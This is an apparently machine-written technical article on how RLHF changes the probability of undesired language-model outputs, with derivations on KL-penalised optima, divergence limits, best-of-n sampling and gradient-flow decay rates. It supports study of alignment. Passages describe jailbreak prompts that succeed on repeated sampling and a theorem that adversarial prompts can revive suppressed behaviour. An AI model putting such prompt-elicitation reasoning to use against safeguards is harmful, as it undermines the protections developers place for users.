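# How reward-based fine-tuning changes the probability of undesired model outputs

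## What is the probability of an undesired output, and why is average reward a poor guide to it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model more likely to produce outputs people prefer. Developers use it partly to make harmful answers rare, but the trained model still gives some probability to outputs they do not want. That probability can be defined exactly, but the average reward, which developers usually watch during training, gives little information about it.

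### A language model as a distribution over outputs

Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $x$, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax exponentiates these scores and divides by their total, which gives probabilities. A sampler picks one token at random in those proportions, appends it to the text, and repeats until it picks an end marker. The probability of a complete output $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$ is therefore a product, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

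$$\pi(y|x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\,|\,x,y_{<j}).$$

In reinforcement learning, such a distribution $\pi$ is called a policy. An exponential is never zero, so the policy gives every output some probability, even absurd or dangerous ones, unless the sampler cuts off the least likely tokens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found many prompts with a small but non-zero chance of a harmful answer, often below 1%. Some were jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that seemed not to work until the researchers sampled from them repeatedly.

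Now collect all the outputs to $x$ that count as failures into one set, the undesired set $B$. The undesired probability is the total the policy gives to that set:

$$p(x)=\sum_{y\in B}\pi(y|x).$$

If the prompt asks how to make chlorine gas, $B$ contains every working recipe in every possible wording. Each wording is improbable on its own, since even at a probability of 0.9 per token, a particular hundred-token answer comes out about 27 times in a million. The probability of an undesired output is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in $B$.

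### RLHF step by step

RLHF is one stage of what developers call post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it between supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer to a maths or coding problem. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced, shows the standard recipe:

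1. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result serves as the reference policy $\pi_0$, the model as it stands before reward training begins.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers each. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and an answer.
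3. The policy generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the policy's parameters to raise the scores.

The reward model's number has a specific meaning. Under the Bradley-Terry model of choice, a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

and training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A gap of 0 points stands for an even choice, a gap of 2 for 88% and a gap of 5 for 99.3%. Only gaps count. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own until someone fixes it by convention.

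Step 3 usually includes a brake. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when $\pi$ puts probability where $\pi_0$ put little. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (some papers call this coefficient $1/\beta$). Practice varies a great deal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 of a reward point, and they thought it might be wholly unnecessary. Lambert notes that many teams who train reasoning models switch the penalty off.

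### The policy-gradient update

Write $V$ for the policy's current average reward on a prompt. The simplest algorithm for raising it, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In words: sample an output, compare its reward with the average, and raise or lower its log-probability in proportion to the difference. That difference, $A(y)=r(y)-V$, is the output's advantage. If $V$ is 0.6, an output that scores 0.9 has an advantage of $+0.3$ and gets a push upward, while one that scores 0.5 has $-0.1$ and gets a weak push downward. Subtracting $V$ leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because the probabilities always sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)]=0$. It does make the estimate less noisy.

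The common algorithms are variations on this update. RLOO, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to language models, estimates $V$ for each sample from the mean reward of the other samples for the same prompt. PPO takes several steps on each batch of samples and stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction. It usually estimates $V$ with a second network. GRPO keeps PPO's limit but replaces the second network with the mean reward of a group of samples. It subtracts this mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives a standardised advantage. If seven of eight sampled answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0, the failure's plain advantage is $-0.875$ and its standardised advantage is about $-2.65$.

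Most theorems about these updates concern a tabular softmax policy, which is simpler than a neural network. Each complete output $y$ has its own free parameter, $\theta_y$, and $\pi(y)$ is $e^{\theta_y}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all outputs. Theorists also often replace separate steps with gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, and measure progress in training time $t$, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) justify using gradient flow by the small learning rates used in post-training. The tabular policy is a more drastic simplification, since changing one answer's probability in a real network changes others as well.

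### One prompt, many prompts, many uses

People use "the probability of failure" for at least three quantities, and these can differ by orders of magnitude.

The probability of an undesired output can mean $p(x)$, the probability on a single prompt $x$, or $\bar p$, the average of $p(x)$ over the prompts users send. Suppose one prompt in ten thousand has $p(x)=1\%$ and all the others have zero. Then $\bar p$ is one in a million, but a user who sends a bad prompt a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one undesired output.

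The remaining quantity is the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, all $n$ succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of some failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

Jones and colleagues use the general form $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ for a list of different prompts with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and call it the aggregate risk. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63.2%. A billion uses would produce about a thousand failures, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-1000}$, or about $5\times10^{-435}$.

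| Undesired probability $p$ | Some failure in 1,000 uses | in 1 million | in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63.2% | practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1.0% |

A billion uses is a realistic figure. According to the same paper, deployed models process billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation set contains hundreds or thousands. One failure in a billion conversations is a nuisance at most if it is a rude reply, but far more serious if it is a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

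### Harmful outputs, low scores and proxy rewards

The undesired set $B$ is defined separately from the reward $r$. $B$ is based on a judgement of harm and $r$ on a model of people's preferences, so an output in $B$ can have a high reward and an output outside $B$ can have a low one.

Low-scoring outputs can be harmless. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) ran experiments where rewards ranged from about $-7$ to 7, and they classed outputs as bad if they scored below $-5$. They chose this cut-off after reading samples, because nonsense and irrelevant text typically scored low but above $-5$. A higher cut-off would have counted gibberish as a dangerous failure.

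Harmful outputs can also score well, sometimes by design. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only for helpfulness therefore tends to favour the more harmful answer to a harmful request. The InstructGPT team asked its contractors to prioritise helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

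Harm is itself hard to judge. OpenAI's contractors at first marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this label because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph is a failure in a chatbot but useful for training a toxicity detector. The contractors instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) separates harm from preference by asking evaluators for a yes-or-no verdict on harm in addition to their preferences.

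The proxy reward, the score that training uses, also differs from the true reward, the score that would express exactly what people want. Nobody has the true reward. Even checks that look objective are proxies. Shang and colleagues point out that unit tests cover only some of the ways code can go wrong, and that a maths checker usually tests only the final answer, not the steps before it.

Bai and colleagues give the clearest example. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed but wrongly says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win (there are 538, and 270 win). The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. If false information counts as a failure, that answer is a misscored output, an undesired output with a high proxy reward. The example proves that such errors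 exist, but we can't infer from it how common they are, because Anthropic's researchers wrote the answer themselves and the reward models had been trained only on text written by language models.

### What an average reward can guarantee

Suppose the reward model scores undesired outputs correctly, meaning each scores at most $r_b$, and that no output scores above $r_{\max}$. How much can we conclude about $p$ from a high average reward $V$?

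Undesired outputs contribute at most $p\,r_b$ to the average, and all the others together at most $(1-p)\,r_{\max}$. So

$$V\le p\,r_b+(1-p)\,r_{\max}=r_{\max}-p\,(r_{\max}-r_b),$$

and, rearranged,

$$p\le\frac{r_{\max}-V}{r_{\max}-r_b}.$$

This holds for any policy, neural network or not. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $r_b=0$, an average reward of 0.99 guarantees that $p$ is at most 1%. If $p$ is 1%, at least one undesired output in a thousand uses is nearly certain, as the table above shows. To guarantee that $p$ is at most one in a million, the average would have to reach 0.999999.

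No tighter bound follows from the same facts. A policy that scores 1 on 99% of its outputs and fails on the rest has an average reward of 0.99 and $p=1\%$. A policy whose outputs are all acceptable and each score 0.99 has the same average, but $p=0$. The average alone therefore can't show whether a policy gives many slightly imperfect answers or a few terrible ones.

Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. The inequality still holds with $\bar p$ in place of $p$, but a model with an average reward of 0.99 can fail every time on one prompt in a hundred.

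The bound is usually even weaker for learned reward models, because their scores have no natural maximum and good answers rarely score near the top. For the range of scores in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, with 7 as the maximum and failures below $-5$, the bound allows a policy with an average reward of 4 to fail up to a quarter of the time. If some undesired outputs score too highly, $r_b$ rises towards $r_{\max}$, the denominator shrinks, and the bound soon becomes uninformative.

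The discussion so far concerns worst cases. In practice, average reward and safety often improve together early in training, but models with nearly the same average reward can still differ in $p$. Zhao and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they could compute $p$ almost exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They counted an output as undesired if it contained a word from a list consisting mostly of swear words. All the training methods reached nearly the same average reward, but the total probability of outputs containing a listed word was much lower for the one method that sought out low-scoring outputs and reduced their probability. This is a toy setting, but it shows the difference in actual trained models.

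Sampling noise hides such differences too. Lowering $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the average reward by at most 0.001 if rewards range from 0 to 1. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 samples has a standard error of about 0.0045, more than four times that increase.

An undesired output that scores 10 points below the rest and has a probability of one in ten thousand lowers the average reward by 0.001 points. Training to maximise that average therefore gains as much from a 0.001-point improvement in the tone of all the other answers as from removing the failure completely. Bai and colleagues conceded that there was "no good reason" to use the preference score directly as the reward, and added in a footnote that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

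## If reward training reached its optimum, how much probability would undesired outputs keep?

For a given reward, reference policy and penalty coefficient $\beta$, exactly one policy earns the most reward after subtracting the KL penalty, and it can be written as a short formula. Undesired outputs keep a nonzero probability under this policy. How much they keep depends on $\beta$ and on how their rewards compare with those of everything else the model might write.

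### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, write $J(\pi)$ for the penalised objective, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from $\pi_0$. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, take logarithms, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substitute for $r(y)$ in $J$. The $\pi_0$ terms cancel and leave

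$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The sum is now the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which vanishes only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum.

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence. The paper also points out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If there were only one such output, the model would write nothing else, even with a perfect reward.

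### From the formula to the odds of failure

Add up $\pi^*(y)$ over the undesired set $B$, do the same over all other outputs, and divide. $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\,|\,B]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\,|\,\text{not }B]}.$$

At the optimum, the odds of an undesired output equal its odds under the reference policy multiplied by a ratio: the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over undesired outputs, divided by its average over all other outputs, where $r$ is the reward. Suppose $p_0=1\%$, every undesired output scores 5 points below every other output, and $\beta=1$. The starting odds are $1/99$ and the ratio is $e^{-5}\approx0.0067$, so the probability of an undesired output at the optimum, $p^*$, is about 0.007%. It would be about 0.08% with $\beta=2$ and about one in two million with $\beta=0.5$.

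If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 points means that a person prefers the undesired answer 0.7% of the time, at odds of about 1 to 148. At $\beta=1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of failure by this same ratio. Lowering $p$ from 1% to one in a billion takes a gap of about 16 points at $\beta=1$, or 1.6 points at $\beta=0.1$.

The averages are taken over exponentials, so the best-scoring members of $B$ count for far more than typical ones, and a few outputs mistakenly scored too high can keep $p^*$ high.

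If $p_0$ is positive and $\beta$ and the rewards are finite, every factor in the formula is positive, so $p^*$ cannot be zero. If rewards span a range of $R$ points, the odds of failure can't rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. Rewards in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues spanned about 14 points. At $\beta=1$, no reward function with that range could bring a 1% failure rate below about 8 in a billion.

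It is a little surprising that the optimum leaves $B$ any probability, because removing $B$ completely adds little divergence. A policy that drops $B$ and otherwise keeps the reference proportions has a divergence of only $-\log(1-p_0)$, or 0.01 for $p_0=1\%$. But the slope of the penalty term $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ goes to minus infinity as $\pi$ approaches zero, so restoring a small enough probability lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward. Korbak and colleagues mention a target that does remove undesired outputs completely. It multiplies $\pi_0(y)$ by 0 if $y$ contains a curse word and by 1 otherwise, then rescales. This is the limit in which curse words have a reward of minus infinity.

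Real training differs from this ideal in several ways. The derivation lets $\pi$ be any distribution, which a network with shared parameters can only approximate. It is also impossible to sample from $\pi^*$ exactly, because the correct probability of the next token requires a sum over every possible continuation, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that training code estimates the divergence from samples and commonly clips the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ to a range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, which changes the objective. Clipping also removes the infinite slope, because the penalty per sample stays constant once an output's probability is below $e^{-\tau}\pi_0(y)$. For an output that scores badly enough,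 the clipped objective is highest at probability zero.

When the KL penalty is weak, the optimum is a poor forecast of $p$ after training. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a reward gap of 5 points would multiply the odds by $e^{-5000}$ at the optimum. No run gets close to that, so the final $p$ depends mainly on how fast training lowers it.

### When does a weaker penalty raise the undesired probability?

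Write $\eta=1/\beta$ for the strength of the tilt and $\pi_\eta$ for the optimal policy at that strength. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\eta$ is the policy's average reward $V$, so

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\log\pi_\eta(y)=r(y)-V.$$

An output gains probability while it scores above the current average and loses probability while it scores below. Summing over $B$, and using the fact that $V$ is the average over $B$ with weight $p$ and over the rest with weight $1-p$, gives

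$$\frac{dp}{d\eta}=p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r\,|\,B]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r\,|\,\text{not }B]\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between an output's reward and whether it belongs to $B$. Weakening the penalty lowers $p$ if undesired outputs score worse on average than the others, and raises it if they score better. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the absolute change is small when $p$ is already small, though the relative change need not be.

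If every undesired output scores below every acceptable one, the difference is negative at any strength, so $p$ keeps falling as the strength increases. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a stronger result for a perfectly aligned reward, one that equals the probability that an output is acceptable. With such a reward, an output's quality is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold after tilting as before. This result doesn't cover the harder case of misspecified rewards, which Gans treats separately.

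The averages in the formula are taken over the current policy's outputs, so they change as the tilt gets stronger, and $p$ can change direction. Suppose a crude reference policy writes gibberish 90% of the time, a good answer 9% of the time and a fluent but rude answer 1% of the time, with scores of $-3$, $3$ and $0$, and only the rude answer counts as undesired. The rude answer scores better than the average of the other outputs, which are mostly gibberish, so a mild tilt makes it more common, and $p$ peaks at 1.7% when $\beta$ is about 2.6. By then good answers are common enough that the average score of the other outputs has risen to match the rude answer's. A stronger tilt therefore makes the rude answer less common, and its probability is 0.54% at $\beta=1$ and 0.03% at $\beta=0.5$.

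### What a limit on the divergence allows

Some developers monitor the divergence and stop training when it reaches a limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports, from experiments by Gao and colleagues, that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early, since it yields more proxy reward at the same divergence but no more true reward. How far could $p$ rise under such a limit if nothing is known about the reward?

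Split the divergence into a part between $B$ and the rest, and parts within each group:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}+p\,K_B+(1-p)\,K_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $K_B$ is the divergence between the two policies' distributions over outputs in $B$, and $K_{\text{rest}}$ is the same for the other outputs. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms are a lower bound on the full sum. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which merging outcomes into groups never increases a divergence. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves the inequality with the same split, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to the probability of solving a maths problem. The bound is exact for a policy that scales the probability of every output in $B$ up by one factor and that of every other output down by another.

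Setting the first two terms equal to the limit and solving for $p$ gives the highest probability of undesired outputs that the limit allows. With natural logarithms, the limit is measured in nats.

| Divergence limit | Starting from 1% | from 1 in a million | from 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

A KL divergence of only 0.1 nats from the starting model is enough to make a one-in-a-million failure twelve thousand times as likely, which raises its probability to about 1.2%. The divergence weights the logarithm of that increase by the new probability, so a huge relative increase adds little to the divergence while the failure is still rare. Making the failure a thousand times rarer in the starting model barely helps, because the starting probability affects the divergence only through its logarithm.

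Ten nats is a small divergence for text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the divergence over a whole output is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 10 nats over a 500-token answer averages 0.02 nats per token. The runs of Bai and colleagues typically stayed below 100 nats, and 13.8 nats are enough to make a one-in-a-million output certain.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds the probability of harmful outputs with Pinsker's inequality, which implies $|p-p_0|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound is easier to use but looser. If $p_0$ is one in a million, the bound allows $p$ to reach 22% at a KL of 0.1 nats and any value at 2 nats or more.

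Developers also usually average the divergence over prompts. The average can be 0.1 nats when the divergence is 13.8 nats on one prompt in 138 and zero on the rest, so the model could fail every time on that one prompt.

These are worst cases, in which training uses all of the allowed divergence to make $B$ more likely. A limit on the divergence does not itself cause this. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that when a hard limit on the divergence replaces the penalty, the solution is again a tilted policy, and the limit determines the strength of the tilt, so whether $p$ rises or falls still depends on the covariance with the reward. The limit only caps how far $p$ can rise, and at the divergences common in practice the cap is close to useless.

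### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling improves outputs without training. It draws $n$ answers from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The probability that the returned answer is undesired is easy to calculate.

If undesired outputs always rank last, the method returns one only when all $n$ samples are undesired, which has probability $p_0^n$. If they always rank first, a single one among the samples is enough, and the probability is $1-(1-p_0)^n$. More generally, suppose the scores in $B$ form one block with no other scores inside it, a fraction $a$ of the reference policy's outputs score below the block, and ties are absent. The returned output lies in $B$ or below it with probability $(a+p_0)^n$ and below it with probability $a^n$, so

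$$p_n=(a+p_0)^n-a^n.$$

The table starts from $p_0=1\%$. Its last column gives Mroueh's upper bound on the divergence from the reference policy, $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$.

| $n$ | $B$ ranks last | $B$ lies between the 90th and 91st percentiles | $B$ ranks first | Divergence at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | $10^{-32}$ | 3.6% | 14.9% | 1.84 nats |
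| 64 | $10^{-128}$ | 0.12% | 47.4% | 3.17 nats |

The middle column rises and then falls for the same reason as in the gibberish example. Outputs that beat 90% of the others tend to win in small groups but lose in large ones.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is nearly the same as the tilted optimum, according to several theorems. Mroueh shows that for bounded rewards the two policies approach each other as $n$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues study a variant that draws $n$ from a Poisson distribution, and find that for uniformly distributed rewards it needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the tilted policy with the same average reward. But two policies can be this close and still give rare failures very different probabilities. For example, suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the undesired set $B$ is the lowest-scoring 1% of outputs. Best-of-16 then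 has an average reward of $16/17$ and a divergence of 1.835 nats. The tilted policy with $\beta=1/17$ has the same average reward, to seven decimal places, and a divergence of 1.833 nats. The probability of an output in $B$ is $10^{-32}$ for best-of-16 and about 8 in a billion for the tilted policy.

### Reward and the square root of the divergence

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the preference score rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ during RLHF. They used a series expansion to explain that, for a small change in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. They also saw a similar pattern in earlier work on rejection sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the best, and suggested that RLHF changes the policy much as rejection sampling from the initial model would. If so, training might mostly concentrate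 probability on outputs the model could already produce. More speculatively, they proposed that the straight line might be an upper limit on reward.

Mroueh later proved a limit of that form. If rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

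For exactly normal rewards, the tilted optimum reaches this limit, because tilting moves the whole bell curve up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and gives a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. If the undesired outputs $B$ are the lowest-scoring 1%, this shift reduces their probability to about 0.009% at a divergence of 1 nat and to about 5 in a trillion at 10 nats. If the reward favoured $B$ instead, the failure rate could be as high as 100% at the same 10 nats, and a plot of average reward against divergence could look the same in both cases.

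### Does any remaining probability matter?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that even a $p$ of one in a billion on ordinary prompts shouldn't reassure developers, because someone can choose a different prompt. They prove within their framework that if training weakens a behaviour without removing it, some prompt will bring it back.

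If a model is a mixture of an ill-behaved text source with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one with weight $1-\alpha$, a prompt acts as evidence about which source is writing. Text that the ill-behaved source is more likely to produce shifts the odds towards it, on average by a factor of at least $e^{\kappa}$ per sentence, where $\kappa$ measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. The prompt length that guarantees undesired output therefore grows only as $\log(1/\alpha)/\kappa$. Making the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer adds $6.9/\kappa$ sentences, or about a third of a sentence in one experiment with Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, where $\kappa$ was estimated at about 20. Best-of-$n$ sampling adds only $(\log n)/\kappa$ sentences.

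Wolf and colleagues also found that $\kappa$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without RLHF. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. This is tentative because nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, and the experiments used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for one of them.

Although any distribution can be split into two parts, the theorem requires the bad part to behave badly after every possible prompt and to stay distinguishable from the good part however long the text gets. A positive probability of failure doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a model writes a bad sentence 1% of the time regardless of what came before, no prompt can raise that chance above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because a persistently bad part would have to produce long runs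 of bad sentences, and the probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length.

Language models do respond to context, so they are not like that model either. Wolf and colleagues leave open how well real models fit the mixture, and they note that scoring behaviour sentence by sentence is a simplification. They also acknowledge that a limit on prompt length could protect a model whose $\alpha$ is small enough. That would be a reason to keep lowering the undesired probability, although protecting against each additional sentence of prompt requires reducing $\alpha$ by another factor of $e^{\kappa}$, about 500 million if $\kappa$ is 20.

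## How fast does the probability of a low-reward output fall during training?

Training with a weak KL penalty usually stops long before it reaches the optimum. In the simplest model, the undesired probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so each further halving takes about as long as all the training before it.

### The rate of change for a single output

Take a tabular softmax policy on one prompt, with no KL penalty. Raising the logit $\theta_y$ raises $\pi(y)$ and lowers every other probability:

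$$\frac{\partial\pi(z)}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(z)\big(\mathbf{1}[z=y]-\pi(y)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z=y]$ is 1 if $z$ is $y$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $r(z)$ and summing over $z$ gives the slope of the average reward, $\pi(y)r(y)-\pi(y)V$. Gradient flow moves each logit at a rate equal to its slope, so

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)A(y).$$

The log-probability is $\theta_y$ minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and that logarithm changes at the rate $\sum_z\pi(z)\frac{d\theta_z}{dt}$. Hence

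$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)=\pi(y)A(y)-\sum_z\pi(z)^2A(z).$$

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give the same equations in their study of how these algorithms learn games.

The first term is the output's own contribution. The sign of the advantage determines its direction. The term includes the factor $\pi(y)$ because the gradient is an average over the policy's own samples, and a rare output seldom appears among them. If an output has a probability of one in a million and an advantage of $-1$, its logit falls by one millionth per unit of training time.

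The second term is the average speed of all the logits, weighted by probability, and is the same for every output. Subtracting it keeps the probabilities summing to one. Common outputs dominate this term because probabilities enter it squared. When a common output with a positive advantage becomes more likely, the term lowers the probability of every other output, regardless of that output's reward.

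### One undesired output and one good one

Suppose the policy can write only two things: an undesired output with probability $p$ and reward 0, and a good output with reward 1. The average reward is $1-p$, so the advantages are $-(1-p)$ and $p$. Substituting these gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-2p^2(1-p)^2.$$

At $p=1\%$, $\log p$ falls at a rate of about 0.0196. Of this, 0.0099 comes from the push on the undesired output itself, and 0.0097 comes from the shared term, which is driven by the good output's rise. Both contributions shrink in proportion to $p$, the first because the policy produces the undesired output less often, and the second because the good output's reward exceeds the average by only $p$.

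Integrating gives the training time needed to get from $p_0$ to $p$:

$$t=\frac12\Big(\frac1p-\frac1{p_0}+\frac1{1-p_0}-\frac1{1-p}\Big)+\log\frac{p_0(1-p)}{p(1-p_0)}.$$

Once $p$ is small, $\frac{1}{2p}$ is much larger than the other terms, so $p\approx\frac{1}{2t}$. Reducing $p$ from 10% to 1% takes about 47 units of training time, and another 47 units only reduce it to about 0.5%. Reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about 500,000 units.

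Convergence theorems have the same form. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the shortfall in reward, which here equals $p$, is at most a constant divided by the number of steps, provided the best output's probability stays above some fixed positive value.

The equation is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so training is just as slow when the policy almost always fails as when it almost never does. The probability of failure takes about 506 units to fall from 99.9% to 50%, but less than 7 to fall from 50% to 10%.

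The probability falls faster in proportion to the reward gap, so a gap of 5 points divides these times by five. A KL penalty slows the fall because it raises the effective reward of an output as its probability drops below the reference value. In the two-output model, this shrinks the effective gap to zero at the optimum $p^*$.

The tabular model's figure of 500,000 can't be converted into a number of steps for a real model, because a learning rate for logits isn't comparable with a learning rate for the weights of a network. The second fall takes about ten thousand times as long as the first, and this ratio is more informative than the figure itself.

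### Many wordings of the same failure

Real failures come in many wordings, and so do good answers. Suppose $k$ equally likely undesired outputs share the probability $p$, and $m$ equally likely good ones share the rest. The same substitution gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-p^2(1-p)^2\Big(\frac1k+\frac1m\Big).$$

With a thousand wordings of each kind, training takes a thousand times longer, and going from 10% to 1% takes about 47,000 units. A paragraph of text has far more than a thousand wordings, so a tabular language model would hardly learn. RLHF can change real models within a practical number of steps only because a network adjusts the probabilities of many wordings together.

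In the extreme case, all the wordings depend on a single choice of behaviour. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy that uses softmax weights to pick one of several fixed behaviours and then writes in that manner. The weights follow the equations above, with whole behaviours in place of outputs. They prove that the weight of every behaviour with less than the highest average reward approaches zero.

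They then built such a model by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", about half the time each. Alice answered questions with one label and refused those with another, and Bob did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with the label Alice answered, rewarding only correct answers, regardless of the name the model used. The model came to answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy on questions with Bob's label fell from 40% to zero. So a network can behave like the two-output model, at least when researchers build it to. The results are reported to two decimal places, which is too coarse to show how the last fraction of a percent declines.

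### Standardised advantages and the natural gradient

Two other update rules make the fall much faster on paper. With the standardised advantages of GRPO, the divisor in a very large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-2\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2},$$

and $p$ eventually falls as $1/t^2$.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the output distribution changes, rather than by how much the parameters change. In the tabular model this cancels the factor $\pi(y)$. Each logit then moves at the rate $A(y)$, the shared term vanishes because advantages average to zero, and

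$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)=A(y).$$

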